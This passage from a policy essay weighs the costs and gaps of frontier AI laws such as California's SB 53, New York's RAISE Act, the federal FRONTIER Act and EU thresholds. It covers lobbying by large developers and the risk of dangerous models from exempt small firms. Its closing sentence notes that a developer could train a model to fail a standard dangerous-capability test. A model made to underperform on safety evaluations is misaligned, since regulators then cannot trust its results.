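There are no good figures yet for the frontier laws, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. But a developer can hardly cross their compute thresholds by accident. At $2.50 per H100 hour, a training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $174 million, and one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $17 million. A well-funded start-up can therefore reach the EU threshold, but only developers that can afford a compliance team can reach the American one.

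Revenue can be a misleading measure of how heavily compliance costs weigh on an AI developer. A company just over the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's second tier has spent $1 billion on AI in three years and may have earned only $50 million. If compliance cost it $2 million a year, the three-year bill would be 12% of its revenue but 0.6% of its spending. The share of spending is the better guide, because a company like this gets most of its money from investors.

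### Do large developers want the rules?

Critics of safety rules often say the biggest developers support them to shut out competitors. In the Washington Examiner in July 2026, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller compared Anthropic's proposals to brand-name drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with a complex compliance framework, but he gave no cost figures.

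The critics have some evidence. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Anthropic recommended its own transparency framework to legislators and endorsed SB 53. In New York, a developer can meet its duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card with the required information. Leading developers were publishing system cards before the law existed, so the duty adds little to their work.

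However, most large companies have opposed the stricter rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Meta and IBM opposed the RAISE bill, arguing that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS. Both are large companies that publish open-weight models. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the June draft of the federal bill (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

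AI companies and investors have funded both supporters and opponents of safety rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the RAISE Act's author, Alex Bores, its main target. It planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against his campaign for Congress, according to press reports cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures cover lobbying on all subjects, so they don't show how much each company spent on safety rules.

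The record of large developers suggests that they accept rules that match what they already do and resist the rest. As a group, they are unlikely to want costly rules to exclude rivals, because they spend so much to defeat such rules. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Fierce opposition led lawmakers to drop the RAISE bill's requirement to hire outside evaluators, and California added a similar requirement to SB 53 and then removed it. This pattern is also a kind of regulatory capture, but it harms the public more than it harms small competitors.

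Anthropic fits this pattern less well because it has asked for rules that go beyond current law. It may sincerely believe the rules are necessary, but it would also gain if they imposed costs on competitors that spend less on safety or publish their model weights. Both motives would lead to the same lobbying, so it makes more sense to ask how a rule would affect a new competitor than what Anthropic wants.

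Supporters of the current laws have a good answer to that question. Bores said the original bill would apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million on training frontier models. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Miller's ten-person start-up would have no duties under the American laws in the table unless it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, a $2 million cost is only 0.4% of revenue.

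Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and report. That seems fair, since a developer can't withdraw the weights later and the bill doesn't make developers wait for permission. A law requiring government approval before every release of weights, whatever the model's size, would come much closer to what Miller fears.

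### Duties that arrive by contract

A small firm that is exempt from a law may still have to meet its requirements because customers or suppliers demand it. The law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister expects duties under the federal draft to spread through vendor contracts and procurement requirements, according to PYMNTS's summary of its analysis.

The hospital firm is below every American compute threshold. New York gives the developer of the firm's underlying model 72 hours to report a critical incident, so the developer might require customers to report suspicious events within 24 hours and keep detailed records. A hospital might also ask for the firm's safety framework, because the hospital's lawyers use the same questionnaire for every AI supplier. If ten hospitals a year send different questionnaires and each takes three days to answer, one of the firm's two regulatory employees spends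 six working weeks on them.

This argument works better against badly designed rules than against rules for large developers. The firm would have much less work if hospitals agreed on a single questionnaire, or if a regulator published standard contract terms that stopped large suppliers from passing on more than they need to. Rules for large developers can also help the firm, because once the developer has to publish a report on each new model, the firm can read about the model's risks without bargaining for the information.

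### A dangerous model from an exempt firm

Birch's customers are spared burdensome paperwork, but Birch's model may still put them at risk. The model may have gained Alder's ability to help with cyberattacks without Alder's safeguards. Birch may not know this, because no American frontier law requires it to check.

Opponents of SB 1047 said a fixed computing threshold could catch routine work while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). More such models fall below a fixed threshold each year as efficiency improves. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance was falling roughly threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years and 4 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold.

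The FRONTIER Act would make this worse. It requires officials to review the thresholds at least every two years but only lets them raise the thresholds. This protects small firms from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The bill's emergency orders also apply only to models above 10²⁶ operations, so the Commerce Department couldn't use one against Birch and would have to use something like the export controls it used in June. California's approach is more flexible, because from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether legislators should update the definitions.

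The European Commission can already designate a smaller model as systemically risky, case by case, based on its capabilities (Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*), and it can take the number of users into account. But it first has to notice the model, and a designation after an open release comes too late for the copies people already have.

Another proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, because rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date. This would cover a large company's risky internal work even when no single model crossed a regulatory threshold, but it would not cover Birch.

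Lawmakers could also set lower thresholds for models trained on dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The current American laws cover only general-purpose models, so they would not apply to a specialised virus-design model, however large.

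The main argument for exempting small firms is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest developers' models and reach open-weight models some months later. Governments that test frontier models therefore get some warning of what cheaper models will soon be able to do, but the warning helps only if someone then checks the cheaper models.

The first check could be very cheap. California's expert report on frontier AI recommended looking at a model's capabilities and effects as well as computation, according to PYMNTS. A law could require anyone who releases a general-purpose model above 10²³ operations to run a short standard test, and impose further duties only if the model scored worryingly high. At the price in the earlier drug-dose example, running SecureBio's 322 questions on virus research would cost about $7, though Birch would also spend some staff time. An honest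 developer that didn't know what it had copied would find out in time to keep the weights private, though a dishonest one could train its model to fail the test.
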